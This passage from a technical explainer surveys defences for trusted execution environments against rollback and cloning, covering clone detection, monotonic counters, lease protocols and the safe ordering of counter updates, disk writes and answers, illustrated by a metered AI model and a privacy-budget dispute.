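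The enclave fills 12 of the 16 places in certain cache sets with data, then repeatedly measures how long it takes to read the data back. If it is alone, its data usually stays in the cache and the reads are fast. A copy of the enclave uses the same sets and also tries to fill 12 places. Since 24 blocks don't fit into 16 places, the copies push out each other's data, and both copies' reads slow down. Letting the copies take turns doesn't hide them, because a paused enclave's data is missing from the cache when it resumes.

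The operating system chooses part of each memory address, so it could try to steer two copies towards different cache sets. It controls four of the bits that select a set, which gives it 2⁴ = 16 choices, and CloneBuster watches all 16. The researchers used a logic solver to show that watching fewer could let the operating system keep the copies in different sets.

Other programs use the cache too, so one slow read is weak evidence of another copy. CloneBuster therefore examines a series of reads and raises an alarm if too many are slow. Its accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of copies detected and is 1 for a perfect detector. On an otherwise idle machine, the score rose from 0.906 with single reads to 0.999 with series of 1,024. With a video encoder also using the cache, the score for the longer series was still 0.994.

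In a test on BI-SGX, CloneBuster missed 0.04% of attacks and raised false alarms in 0.15% of honest runs, while slowing the program by about 4%. Even this false alarm rate matters if the program checks often. If the metered model checked once per query at that rate, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 honest queries would be

1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

The program should therefore repeat the test before it does anything drastic, such as deleting the model's key.

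CloneBuster can also allow a fixed number of copies, for instance when a service needs a spare. If each enclave fills six places in a set of 16, two enclaves fit, but a third would bring the total to 18 and trigger the alarm.

The method has several limits:

- It finds copies only on the same machine, and it doesn't detect rollback, so the program still needs a counter.
- The enclave has to know the layout of the processor's cache. The researchers assume that the cloud provider reports this honestly and that the attacker has only taken over the operating system.
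- The timing code must run without interruption whenever a copy could do harm. The researchers leave open whether a host could avoid detection by interrupting the enclave only occasionally, and their prototype does not defend against a host that slows the thread used as a timer.
- The host can cause false alarms by filling the cache with other data. This stops the service, which the host could do anyway.

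CloneBuster is not reliable for the metered model because it assumes honest reporting about the processor. The customer owns the server, has a reason to lie about the processor, and has enough control to interfere with the timing. CloneBuster is better suited to a service in a reputable data centre, as an addition to a counter.

### Allowing one copy at a time with leases

A service with a network connection can ask a trusted server for permission to run. In the simplest design, each enclave contacts the server when it starts, and the server refuses if another copy is already running. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) explains why this fails. If the old copy stops replying, the server can't tell whether it has crashed or the host is blocking its messages. Admitting a new copy risks having two at once, but if the server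 waits for a reply, a single crash could shut the application down for good.

Their system, LLD, solves this with *leases*, permissions that lapse after a set time unless renewed. Code inside the enclave takes control at least once a second and before any system call that could send out data or change stored data. If the enclave has lost its lease, this code shuts it down. A copy that has lost its lease may keep computing briefly, but it can't send out or store the result.

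The server must also wait before it gives the lease to a new copy. Suppose the old lease ends at time *T*, each clock may be wrong by up to ε, and the old copy checks its lease every *P* seconds. The two clocks can differ by 2ε, and the old copy may have just made a check, so the server waits until

*T* + 2ε + *P*.

With ε = 0.1 seconds and *P* = 1 second, the new copy can start 1.2 seconds after the old lease ends. The calculation relies on a clock whose error stays within ε even when the host tries to distort it. Fernandez and colleagues assume such a clock but do not describe how to build one.

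A host that cloned the lease server could obtain two leases for one application. LLD therefore stores the leases on a small group of machines, each with its own monotonic counter, and allows only one copy of the storage program on each machine. The counter holds a number *C* and the identifier of the copy in charge. A new copy reads this pair and tries to replace it with *C* + 1 and its own random identifier. If the write fails, the new copy shuts down. If it succeeds, the new copy waits for *P* + 4ε before starting work, which gives the old copy time to read the counter, see the new identifier and stop. An automated checker went through about 450 million states of a model of this protocol without finding two copies in charge at once. The test used small, fixed values for the clock error and the checking interval.

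In tests, each counter write took about 40 milliseconds. Full protection slowed the database that stores the leases by 43% to 49%. An ordinary database server running under LLD slowed by less than 12% on a standard transaction benchmark. The paper attributes the smaller slowdown to caching and other features that reduce how often this server reads and writes storage.

The offline metered server can't reach a lease server, but it could use the local protocol if it had a trustworthy counter and clock. Comparing the counter before every answer is simpler because it needs no clock, although it uses up one counter step per query. Leases don't replace rollback protection, since the only copy with a valid lease could still load last week's allowance. If the developer lets the server go online and requires a lease, a copy that the customer cuts off from the network can keep answering only until its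 lease lapses.

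## Choosing a counter on a single machine

The offline metered server can resist rollback and copying only if it has a monotonic counter, a number that nobody, including the server's owner, can decrease. The counter must survive a power cut and be stored outside the disk. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic check that uses such a counter.

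1. To save its state, the enclave increases the counter and seals the new value together with the state.
2. To load a file, the enclave reads the value *c* inside it and asks the counter for its current value *m*.
3. If *c* = *m*, the enclave accepts the file. If *c* is lower, it refuses to run.

An old file fails because each later save raised *m*, and the host can't change the *c* inside a sealed file. (An honest crash between the counter update and the disk write produces the same mismatch, so the order of the steps matters too.)

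The host usually carries the messages between the enclave and the counter, so it can cheat in three ways. It could record the reply "7" and replay it months later with an old file. To prevent this, the enclave should send a random challenge with each request, and the counter should authenticate its reply together with the challenge. The host could also set up a second counter and leave it at 7, so the sealed file should identify the counter it belongs to. Finally, the host could delete the counter, so the program must never respond to a missing counter or a missing file by creating a new allowance.

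Every save has to wait for the counter. If an update takes *t* seconds, the program can save at most 1/*t* times a second.

### The counter in early SGX

An SGX processor gives enclaves no persistent storage of their own. Intel's first solution used the management engine, a small separate processor in the chipset with its own firmware and protected storage. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang) explains how a small amount of that storage could serve many programs.

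Intel's Platform Services Enclave keeps a database of all the counters on the machine. It arranges them as the leaves of a hash tree, in which each parent node holds a hash of the two nodes below it. Changing any counter therefore changes the top hash, which is the only part of the tree the management engine stores. To increase a counter, the enclave checks the counter's branch against the stored hash, changes the leaf, recomputes the hashes above it and sends the new top hash to the engine. If the host restores an old database, its top hash no longer matches the one in the engine.

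Each counter has a unique identifier and an access rule based on the signing key or measurement of the enclave that created it. The rule blocks other programs but not other copies of the same program.

Although the host can't lower one of these counters, it can delete all of them. *ROTE* (Matetic et al., 2017) found that reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard battery deleted every counter on the machine. A customer can do either in a few minutes, so the program must stop if its counter is missing.

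The counters were also slow. Brandenburger and colleagues measured about 60 ms per increment on Windows. Intel's Linux development kit had no counter at the time, so they simulated one with a 60 ms delay per increment, and their test database then managed 12 operations a second. Matetic and colleagues measured 80 to 250 ms per increment and 60 to 140 ms per read, depending on the computer. They also found that the memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes, a limit that a program saving every 250 ms would reach in about three days. Every program's increments rewrite the same top hash, so all the programs on a machine probably share this limit.

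Intel has since withdrawn the service. According to an Intel support page last reviewed in August 2021, server hardware has no Platform Services Enclave, Linux lost support with version 2.9 of the development kit, and Windows 10 was still supported. But a support employee on Intel's forum said that no platform had the service any more, explaining that most SGX customers use servers, which don't ship with the management engine. This conflict over Windows hardly affects a new design, because Intel has deprecated SGX on desktop processors.

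### TPM chips

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, traditionally a separate chip, that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. It also has counters and a small amount of non-volatile memory. When Parno and colleagues examined both in 2011, the TPM specification required at least four counters, but a chip had to support only one increment every five seconds. The memory was faster, taking 34 to 82 ms per write and 10 to 15 ms per read in their tests, but manufacturers expected it to last only about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, it would wear out in about 28 hours.

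More recent figures are somewhat better. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) lists about 25 ms per TPM write, 15 ms per read and a lifetime of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. Continuous writing at full speed would still exhaust that lifetime in two to ten hours.

A TPM records which software has started in a set of registers, and it can restrict part of its memory to one program by checking them. This works well for the small protected programs that Parno and colleagues studied, which the TPM measures directly, but badly for SGX, because the registers describe the host's software and don't distinguish one enclave from another. An enclave can instead protect its counter with a random password, which it seals and sends to the TPM only in encrypted form.

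Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* notes that some cloud providers use a TPM for counters on Linux servers, and suggests reaching outside services through the untrusted part of the application. The host therefore relays messages between the enclave and the TPM. TPM 2.0, the current standard, lets the chip sign a counter's value together with a challenge, so the host can't forge or replay the answer. The enclave still has to know which TPM's signature to accept, because otherwise the customer could plug in a second chip.

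The TPM's owner can normally delete a counter. Under TPM 2.0, a new counter starts above the highest value that any deleted counter reached, so the owner can't return to an old count by deleting the counter and creating a new one.

### Flash memory with a replay-protected block

Many phones, cars and small devices store data on eMMC or UFS flash chips, which contain a *replay-protected memory block* (RPMB). An installer writes a secret key into the chip, and nobody can change the key afterwards. To write to the block, trusted software sends the data, the current value of the chip's write counter, and an authentication code computed with the key. The chip accepts the request only if the code and the counter value are right, and then adds one to the counter. If the host replays an old request, the chip rejects it because its counter value is out of date.

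Hartono and colleagues used the RPMB of a USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick. They report 20 ms per write, 3.8 ms per read and a limit of 2³² − 1 writes, or about 4.3 billion. At one write a second, the counter would reach that limit in 136 years. The limit reflects only the counter's 32-bit size, so the flash may fail earlier.

The key binds the block to a program. A replacement chip won't have it, so the enclave can detect a swap. But the installer sends the key to the chip unencrypted, and anyone who intercepts it can later forge requests and replies. Hartono and colleagues assume that this step happens in a trusted setting. For the metered model, the developer would have to install the key before shipping the device to the customer. Each chip has only one key, so if several programs need counters, trusted software has to hold the key and divide the block among them.

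### One-way fuses

Blowing a fuse in a chip permanently changes a bit from 0 to 1. Ordinary binary counting sometimes has to change a bit back to 0, as in going from 1 (01) to 2 (10), so a fuse counter instead counts the number of blown fuses. A bank of *n* fuses therefore allows only *n* increments over the life of the chip.

Fuses suit numbers that change a few times a year, such as the minimum version of a chip's firmware. Reinstalling software or removing a battery can't reset them. An allowance that changes with each query would need 1,000 new fuses for each purchase the customer makes, although the developer could instead use a single fuse to mark each purchase as spent. Ordinary programs usually can't access fuses, because the chip's firmware controls them.

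### Keyfort

The slow step in the designs above is writing to non-volatile memory. Keyfort instead keeps its counters in the working memory of trusted firmware. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues described it in March 2026 in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*. They built it for RISC-V, an open processor design that carmakers' suppliers are adopting. A TEE on RISC-V relies on a *security monitor*, a small program that runs with more privilege than the operating system and isolates enclaves from each other. Car software includes much that needs this protection, such as paid features that an owner might try to use without paying.

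For each counter, the monitor stores an identifier, a value and the software ID of the enclave that owns it. Before an enclave can read or increase a counter, the monitor checks that the enclave's software ID matches the stored one. The software ID stays the same across versions, so an updated program keeps its counter, whereas it would lose access to one tied to its exact code. By default, the monitor also allows only one running enclave with a given measurement, though a developer can set a higher limit.

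On a small 1.5 GHz board, using the counter added between 0.88% and 1.63% to the time to read or write a 16-byte state, and less than 0.01% for a 1 MB state. Each counter takes 24 bytes, and the code for state continuity is about 160 lines.

These figures leave out the slowest step, which is saving the counters to storage that survives a restart. The monitor's memory is lost when the machine restarts, and an attacker who controls the power can restart it at will. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the counters then need rollback-resistant storage, such as an RPMB, but they don't report how long writing to it takes. Saving the counters only at shutdown would not be enough because the customer can cut the power without warning, so the monitor would have to store each new value before the program acts on it. With the RPMB that Hartono and colleagues used, that would add about 20 ms to every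 update. Keyfort's reported speed therefore applies only when the host can restart enclaves but not the whole machine.

### What current TEEs provide

None of the main server TEEs gives programs a lasting counter of its own.

- **SGX on servers** has no counter, because Platform Services depended on the management engine, which servers almost always lack.
- **TDX** offers its guests 21 functions in the September 2025 specification from Intel, and none of them is a counter. One function extends a run-time measurement register, which can only move forward, but the register starts afresh when the host builds a new virtual machine.
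- **SEV-SNP** has no trusted counter either, according to Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*. They assume that a designer will add a TPM, a separate hardware security module or a counter service.
- **Arm CCA**, Arm's technology for confidential virtual machines, gives guests commands for attestation, measurements and memory in version 1.0 of its monitor specification, but no counter. A designer should check the version that a particular machine runs.

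Anyone who needs a counter on these platforms must therefore find it elsewhere on the machine or on the network.

### Virtual TPMs

The TPM inside a cloud virtual machine is usually a *virtual TPM*, a program that accepts the same commands as the chip. Its "non-volatile memory" is data that some other system stores, often in a file beside the virtual machine's disk. A virtual TPM therefore does not by itself prevent rollback, though cloud customers often assume it does.

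Suppose the metered model runs in a confidential virtual machine and keeps its counter in a virtual TPM. The host copies both the disk and the TPM's file while the counter is at 7. After the customer has used up the allowance, the host restores both copies. The enclave's file and the virtual TPM now both contain 7, so the check passes.

Some providers run the virtual TPM inside the TEE, where the host can't read or alter its memory. This protects the TPM's keys, but the TPM still loses its counters at each restart unless it saves its state. If it saves that state on the host's disk, even encrypted, it needs its own way to check that the host has returned the latest copy. That check must ultimately rely on storage that the host can't roll back, such as a physical chip or a group of other machines.

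A buyer can ask the provider four questions:

- Does the TPM's certificate come from a chip maker or from the cloud provider? A certificate from the provider suggests a virtual TPM.
- Where does the virtual TPM run, and does the machine's attestation cover its code?
- Where does its permanent state go, and what would reject an older copy?
- What happens to its counters when somebody clones the machine, restores a backup or moves the machine to other hardware?

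The buyer can also test the service by creating a TPM counter, raising it to 5 and taking a snapshot of the whole machine. The buyer then raises the counter to 8, restores the snapshot and reads the counter again. If it reads 5, the service offers no protection against rollback. A reading of 8 is weaker evidence of protection, because the test covers only the restore function that customers can use, and the provider's staff may have other tools.

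### Matching a counter to the workload

| Where the counter is kept | Time per update | Life at one update a second | Who can erase it | What ties it to one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's management engine (withdrawn) | 60–250 ms (2017) | 12 days | Anyone who can reinstall the platform software or remove the battery | Signing key or measurement |
| TPM memory | 34–82 ms (2011), about 25 ms (2024) | 28 hours (2011), 3 to 16 days (2024) | The TPM's owner | Record of started software, or a password |
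| RPMB | 20 ms (2024) | Up to 136 years | Nobody, but the host can remove the chip | A key installed once |
| Fuses | Seldom matters, as updates are rare | One second per fuse | Nobody | The chip's firmware |
| Keyfort | Under 2% of the time to save or load, before any flash write | Depends on the flash behind it | Anyone who can restart the machine, unless flash holds the value | Software ID |

The slow counters are good enough for some jobs. Enforcing an allowance of 1,000 queries takes 1,000 updates, about 1% of what even a 2011 TPM could handle before wearing out. The delay is also acceptable, since a user who waits several seconds for a model's answer won't notice another 25 ms. But an allowance of 10 million queries would wear the chip out.

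The program can reduce the number of counter updates by reserving queries in blocks. For example, it can subtract 100 from the allowance, increase the counter once, seal the result and then answer 100 queries from memory. At that block size, 10 million queries take 100,000 updates. Running extra copies of the program doesn't give the customer more queries, because a copy that starts later loads the reduced allowance, and one that started earlier detects that the counter has changed when it tries to reserve a block. But a crash loses the customer the rest of the current block, up to 100 paid queries, so the developer has to choose a block size that both sides can accept.

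A local counter also ties the program to one machine. Brandenburger and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage, because cloud services often move between servers, and moving a counter safely requires a migration procedure with a trusted party. If the server breaks, its counter is lost, and the sealed file is useless even on an identical replacement.

The same check also blocks honest administrators from restoring a backup, because it does not distinguish a repair from an attack. Burke and colleagues address this with REBOUND, which treats an authorised return to old data as a new event. A trusted monitor checks the request against a policy, records it in a tamper-evident log and seals the restored data under a new, higher counter value. In tests on a software release system, this added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones.

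## Ordering the counter update, the disk write and the answer

A counter lets the enclave recognise the current sealed file, but the enclave can't update the counter and the disk at the same instant. The power may fail between the two updates, either by accident or because a hostile customer cuts it. The enclave needs an order of steps that keeps it safe and lets it restart no matter when the power fails.

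The enclave does three things for each query: it advances its *freshness tag*, saves its new state and releases the answer. The freshness tag is a counter value or hash that the enclave keeps in trusted storage and compares with the one inside the sealed file.

### The six possible orders

Suppose the sealed file records 400 remaining queries and tag 7, and the trusted storage also holds tag 7. After one more query, the file should record 399 and tag 8. An honest host keeps the old file until the update is complete.

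| Order | Power fails after the first step | Power fails after the second step | Can the host time the computation and then cancel the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, state, answer | Stuck | Customer pays but gets no answer | No, if the enclave computes after moving the tag |
| Tag, answer, state | Stuck | Stuck, though the customer has the answer | No, if the enclave computes after moving the tag |
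| State, tag, answer | Enclave resumes from the old file | Customer pays but gets no answer | Yes, unless the enclave knows its new state in advance |
| State, answer, tag | Enclave resumes from the old file | Free answer | Yes |
| Answer, state, tag | Free answer | Free answer | Yes |
| Answer, tag, state | Free answer | Stuck, though the customer has the answer | Yes |

The enclave has to save the new state first, then move the tag, and only then release the answer. If it releases the answer before moving the tag, the customer can get the answer free, because the old file still matches the tag. If it moves the tag before saving the new state, a crash between the two steps can leave the enclave stuck, because no file on the disk carries tag 8.

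That order still loses an answer if the power fails just before the release. Many programs also don't know their new state until they have done the computation, so they have to compute before updating the tag. A host can measure how long the computation takes and then cut the power before the update, leaving the program with no record of the query.

The metered model can avoid this weakness because the charge is known in advance. It can save 399, advance the tag to 8 and only then compute the answer. If it crashes, the customer loses at most one paid answer. A PIN checker can do the same by counting each attempt before it checks the PIN. Other programs can't, either because the new state depends on the result or because losing an answer would be unacceptable.

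### Two sealed files with the same number

Storing the answer in the sealed file lets the program send it again after a restart, but with a plain counter this also allows a new attack. Suppose the digital wallet holds 100 euros and its counter is at 7.

1. The owner asks the wallet to pay shop A. The wallet seals a file containing a zero balance, the signed payment to A and the number 8.
2. The owner cuts the power before the counter moves, then restarts the wallet from the old file, which still matches.
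3. The owner asks it to pay shop B. The wallet seals a second file with the number 8, advances the counter to 8 and releases the payment to B.
4. The owner restarts the wallet with the first file. Its number matches the counter, so the wallet sends the payment to A as well.

The wallet has now signed two payments with the same 100 euros. A simple query allowance doesn't have this problem, because both files would record the same number of remaining queries. For more complicated state, the trusted storage should hold a hash of the file or of the inputs that led to it, so only one of the two files can match.

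### Watching a two-phase commit

Databases often coordinate several machines with *two-phase commit*, in which each machine prepares a change and makes it final only when a coordinator orders it to. Parno and colleagues considered adapting this to protected programs, with the host as coordinator.

In their version, the program runs the request and gives the host its new state and output, both encrypted. It also signs a statement that links the current hash in trusted storage to the proposed next one. The host writes all of this to disk and tells the program to commit. The program then checks the statement, updates the trusted hash and returns the decrypted output. If the power fails after the update, the host can give the program the saved output to decrypt again.

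This design can recover from any crash, and the host never reads an output before the commit. But the host sees how long the request took and how large the encrypted output is before it decides whether to commit. For example, a customer of the metered model could tell from the size that an answer is only a short refusal, and abandon the query without paying. With a password checker, if right and wrong guesses took different amounts of time to check, the host could make unlimited guesses by committing only the right one.

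Padding every output to the same length hides the outputs' size but not their timing. The design is also slow because each request needs two calls to the program. Parno and colleagues rejected it for both reasons.

### How Memoir commits to the input first

Memoir avoids the conflict by saving the input before the computation instead of saving the result afterwards. Its freshness tag is a hash of every request the program has ever accepted, in order. The tag starts at *h*₀ = 0, and request *r*ₙ changes it to

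*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. This is a *hash chain*. Changing, removing or reordering any request would change the final hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different series of requests that gives the same one.

A request then goes through these steps.

1. The host's software makes sure that the latest sealed state and the new request are both on disk.
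2. It starts the program and passes it the state and the request.
3. The program checks that the state is genuine and that its tag equals the trusted tag, *h*ₙ₋₁.
4. The program computes *h*ₙ and writes it to trusted storage.
5. The program carries out the request.
6. The program seals the new state with *h*ₙ and hands it to the host together with the answer.

If the power fails before step 4, the program has computed nothing and the host can submit any request. If it fails later, the trusted tag is *h*ₙ but the newest file may still contain *h*ₙ₋₁. The host supplies that file and the last request, and the program checks whether hashing them together gives *h*ₙ. A match proves that the program had already accepted this request from this state, so it carries out the request again. A different request gives a different hash, and the program refuses it. The power can fail again during recovery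 without harm, because recovery doesn't change the tag.

Step 4 has to come before step 5 to prevent a timing attack. Suppose a wrong password always takes at least *t* seconds to check and a right one takes less. If the tag moved only after the check, an attacker could wait *t* seconds, cut the power if no answer had arrived, and try another password. Because the tag moves before the check, the attacker can only repeat the same wrong guess.

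Repeating a request is safe only if it gives exactly the same result, so the program must be *deterministic*. Memoir takes random numbers from a generator whose internal state is part of the sealed file, so a repeated request draws the same numbers. A program that needs the time receives it as part of the request. Memoir doesn't support programs that run several threads at once, because their results can depend on which thread finishes first. A large AI model's output can also change when a request is repeated, because rounding errors depend on the order in which parallel threads add numbers.

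Memoir loads the program afresh for every request, but a server enclave can stay in memory. Parno and colleagues describe how such a program could save its full state only occasionally, for instance after every 100th request. To recover, the host supplies the last saved state and all later requests in order. The program hashes them in sequence and accepts them only if the result equals the trusted tag. It still has to update the tag in trusted storage for every request, so this reduces only disk writes.

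The same guarantee allows safe upgrades. The old version checks the new one's identity, encrypts its state for the new version and enters a final state in which it refuses all further requests. Because Memoir treats these steps as one request, a crash can't leave some done and others not, and the host can't roll the old version back and run both.

### Avoiding most of the slow writes with backup power

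Memoir's basic form writes on every request to TPM memory that is slow and wears out with repeated writes. The optimised form, Memoir-Opt, keeps most of the tag in a TPM register, which is faster to update and doesn't wear out. Software can change this register only by *extending* it, which replaces its value *p* with a hash of *p* and some new data. Restarting the computer resets the register to zero.

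The tag now has two parts, *n* in the permanent memory and *p* in the register. Each request extends *p* and leaves *n* unchanged. Just before the computer shuts down, a checkpoint routine replaces *n* with Hash(*n* ‖ *p*), so that the value in permanent memory again covers the whole history.

An attacker could unplug the machine before the checkpoint runs. The register would then return to zero while *n* kept its old value, and the sealed file from the last start-up would match again. Memoir-Opt therefore sets a *guard bit* in the permanent memory when the program first extends the register, and the checkpoint clears it. If the register is zero and the guard bit is still set, the checkpoint never ran, and the program refuses to continue.

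The attacker could then try to rebuild an old register value by extending the register with some of the earlier requests. To prevent this, the program mixes a secret into everything it adds to the register.

A sudden power failure leaves an honest owner in the same position as the attacker, with a program that will never run again. Memoir-Opt therefore needs a backup power supply that lasts long enough for the checkpoint. The checkpoint must also run when the operating system crashes, so Parno and colleagues proposed putting it in the processor's system management mode, which can interrupt all other software, but they didn't build that part. The design suits a well-run data centre better than a server in a customer's office.

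### What Memoir costs and what its proof covers

Parno and colleagues timed 1,000 requests to a program that does nothing and has 1 KB of state. Starting the program took about 50 ms, and encrypting and authenticating its state added 7 ms. Rollback protection added another 76 ms, with 43 ms spent writing the request to disk and 33 ms writing the tag to the TPM. The total of 133 ms per request allows about seven requests a second. The test machine had an ordinary hard disk, and a solid-state drive would shorten the disk write considerably.

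Memoir-Opt saved 17 ms per request, because it avoided the 33 ms write but took 16 ms to read and extend the register. The larger benefit is less wear on the permanent memory, which it writes to only twice each time the computer starts, once to set the guard bit and once for the checkpoint. Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years, which corresponds to about one restart a day if the memory can endure 100,000 writes.

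Parno and colleagues also proved the design safe in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. They wrote the proofs by hand, and software checked all 5,816 steps. The proofs start from a simple ideal system in which each request begins from the state the previous one left. A more detailed model of Memoir adds the disk, the memory, the TPM and an attacker who can restart the machine and put almost anything in memory except a forged authentication code. The proofs show that the ideal system could do everything the detailed model can do. A further proof connects Memoir-Opt to the basic design.

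These proofs cover safety, but they don't show that the program can always restart after a crash. They apply to the design, not to the 1,831 lines of C that Parno and colleagues wrote for Memoir's trusted library. The model also doesn't represent running time, so the proofs don't cover the argument for moving the tag before the computation.

### Ariadne's single-bit update

Memoir's tag is a 20-byte hash, so each update changes many bits of trusted permanent memory. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) reduces the change to a single bit per update, the theoretical minimum. If no bit changed, the memory would be the same before and after the update, and the program couldn't distinguish the old file from the new one.

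Ordinary binary counting changes about two bits per step on average and sometimes many more. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) changes all three. A *Gray code* puts the same numbers in an order in which neighbours differ by one bit:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Changing only one bit per update also helps when the power fails in the middle of a write. An interrupted change from 011 to 100 could leave 111 or 000 in memory, and neither matches any recent file. When only one bit changes, the memory holds either the old value or the new one. Changing fewer bits also reduces wear in memory that can rewrite single bits, but many flash chips erase whole blocks, which removes much of that benefit.

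Strackx and Piessens also require that once a program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances. A simple definition of rollback protection can miss this requirement. The wallet's double payment violates it. Memoir meets it by including the input in the hash. A counter value doesn't identify an input, so a design that stores only a counter must enforce the requirement another way.

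### The dispute over privacy budgets

Programs that enforce a privacy budget must also choose between these orders, and two research groups chose differently. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes the order ElephantDP follows for each query.

1. The enclave computes the noisy answer and the remaining budget.
2. It seals the query, the answer, the budget and a sequence number, and saves the file to disk.
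3. It sends the sequence number and a hash of the encrypted file to a trusted record, which accepts only the next number in sequence.
4. Once the record confirms the update, the enclave releases the answer.

If the power fails between steps 2 and 3, the restarted enclave finds a file whose number is one higher than the number in the record. It registers that file and then sends the stored answer. It never recomputes an answer, because each recomputation would add fresh noise and the host could average the noise away. The hash covers the encrypted file because a host that saw a hash of the plain answer could test guesses against it.

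Jin and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the host, the network and the queries learns no more from ElephantDP than from an honest data holder. With the trusted record running on three SGX machines, ElephantDP answered between 15 and 160 queries a second and took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long per query as a system without this protection.

The proof assumes that the host can't learn anything from timing. Kirschte and colleagues, who designed the MammothDP system, show that a host that can learn from timing can get around the privacy budget. The host asks a question, records how long the enclave takes, stops it before step 2 and asks again. The budget never goes down, so the host can repeat this any number of times with any question. The attack works for the same reason as the one on two-phase commit: ElephantDP controls the release of results but not the computation.

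The timing test by Kirschte and colleagues, in which one extra record changed the running time, used a setting that should have given strong privacy (ε = 0.1). A simple threshold on the running time identified 29% of the cases it was looking for, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. With that false alarm rate, ε = 0.1 should limit detection to about

e^0.1 × 0.2% ≈ 0.22%,

so the running time gave away over 100 times more than the privacy guarantee allows.

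Jin and colleagues excluded timing attacks from their scope and warned that an interrupted query could leak information if its computation had observable side effects. Their proof holds under its assumption, but that assumption is very hard to meet, because even a program that spends exactly the same time on every record can take longer when there is one more record. MammothDP's order is therefore the better choice against a hostile host.

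MammothDP adapts Memoir to training on sensitive data. Before training starts, the enclave seals a copy of the incoming data, adds the data to the hash chain and writes the new tag to a TPM. After a crash, the enclave can only repeat the same training run. Its random numbers come from a fixed seed, so the repeat uses the same noise and should give the host no new timing information. The data owners jointly create the seed during setup, and an honest owner contributes only once. If the host deletes the sealed file to get a fresh privacy budget, it can't complete setup again without that owner.

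Protection against rollback added 5.0 seconds to each training call, and recovering from a crash took as long. Most of this time was spent authenticating the exchange with the TPM, while sealing took about a millisecond. The delay matters little when training takes minutes, but users of a chat service would notice it. A designer should time the whole authenticated exchange, since the time for a bare write can be misleading.

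MammothDP also gives up ElephantDP's protection against parallel copies. If two copies of ElephantDP start from the same file, the trusted record accepts an update from only one. MammothDP needs only plain reads and writes, so that it can use an ordinary TPM. Its published algorithm reads the tag, checks it and overwrites it later, so two copies could both read the old tag before either writes, and both would then compute from the same budget. Its informal security argument covers old files and tampering with the TPM but not parallel copies.

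A designer can close this gap with a TPM 2.0 memory location that the chip updates only by extending it, like the register in Memoir-Opt but non-volatile. The enclave extends the location with its new input, reads the result back and computes only if the result equals the hash it expected. If another copy has extended the location in the meantime, the hashes differ and the enclave stops.

### One query from start to finish

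The metered model can use this combination of Memoir's order and an extendable TPM location. Suppose the customer has asked 600 questions. The sealed file *F*₆₀₀ contains an allowance of 400, the state of the random number generator and the tag *h*₆₀₀, and the TPM also holds *h*₆₀₀. The customer now asks question *q*₆₀₁.

1. The host's software writes *q*₆₀₁ to disk and waits until the disk confirms that the data is permanent.
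2. The enclave opens *F*₆₀₀, reads the TPM with a fresh random challenge and finds that the tags match.
3. The enclave extends the TPM location with *q*₆₀₁ and reads back *h*₆₀₁ = Hash(*h*₆₀₀ ‖ *q*₆₀₁), as expected.
4. The enclave starts running the model.
5. The power fails halfway through the answer. The disk holds *F*₆₀₀ and *q*₆₀₁, and the TPM holds *h*₆₀₁.
6. After the restart, the enclave opens *F*₆₀₀ and finds that its tag is out of date. It hashes *h*₆₀₀ with the saved question and gets *h*₆₀₁, which shows that it had already accepted this question.
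7. The enclave runs the model again with the same random numbers, reduces the allowance to 399, seals *F*₆₀₁ with the tag *h*₆₀₁ and hands over the file and the answer.

The enclave deducts one question from the customer's allowance and the customer receives one answer. A dishonest customer can interfere at step 6 but gains nothing. Submitting a different question gives the wrong hash. Restoring *F*₀, with its allowance of 1,000, also fails, unless the enclave accepts longer replays and the customer supplies all 601 questions in order. Then the enclave produces the same 601 answers and again arrives at an allowance of 399. A second copy of the enclave stops at step 3 if the first has already moved the tag.

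The protection is weaker if the model's arithmetic isn't fully repeatable, because the customer could crash the enclave after each answer and collect many different answers to one question while being charged for only one. If the developer can't make the arithmetic repeatable, it is simpler to charge in advance and let the customer lose an answer if the enclave crashes.

In this example, the host knows the question. In a cloud service, the client's question usually arrives encrypted under a temporary key that the enclave loses in a crash. The enclave must therefore seal a copy of the question before it moves the tag, as MammothDP does with training data.

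### Crash points to test

A tester can stop the program at each of these points and check what happens after a restart. The table assumes Memoir's order.

| Where the power fails | Correct result after restart |
|---|---|
| While the host is saving the request | The program resumes from the old state, and the tag hasn't moved |
| After the request is on disk but before the tag moves | The program accepts this request or another one, and has computed nothing |
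| While the tag is changing | The trusted storage holds the old tag or the new one, never a mixture |
| After the tag moves but before the computation starts | The program accepts only the saved request |
| During the computation | The repeated run gives exactly the same answer and new state |
| While the host is saving the new state | The old file is still intact, and the program repeats the request from it |
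| After the host saves the new state but before the client gets the answer | The host can still replay the request from the previous file |
| During recovery | A second recovery gives the same result as the first would have |
| During first-time set-up | The program finishes the set-up or stops, and never grants a second allowance |
| During an upgrade | Exactly one version can continue |

The tester should repeat each case as a hostile host would, with a different request, an older file, a missing file and a second copy running. Cutting the power as well as stopping the process is worthwhile, because a disk may report a write as finished while the data is still in its temporary memory. If the program moves its tag after such a false report and the power then fails, an honest customer can lose the request needed for recovery and never be able to restart the model.

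## Keeping the latest state on a group of machines or with clients

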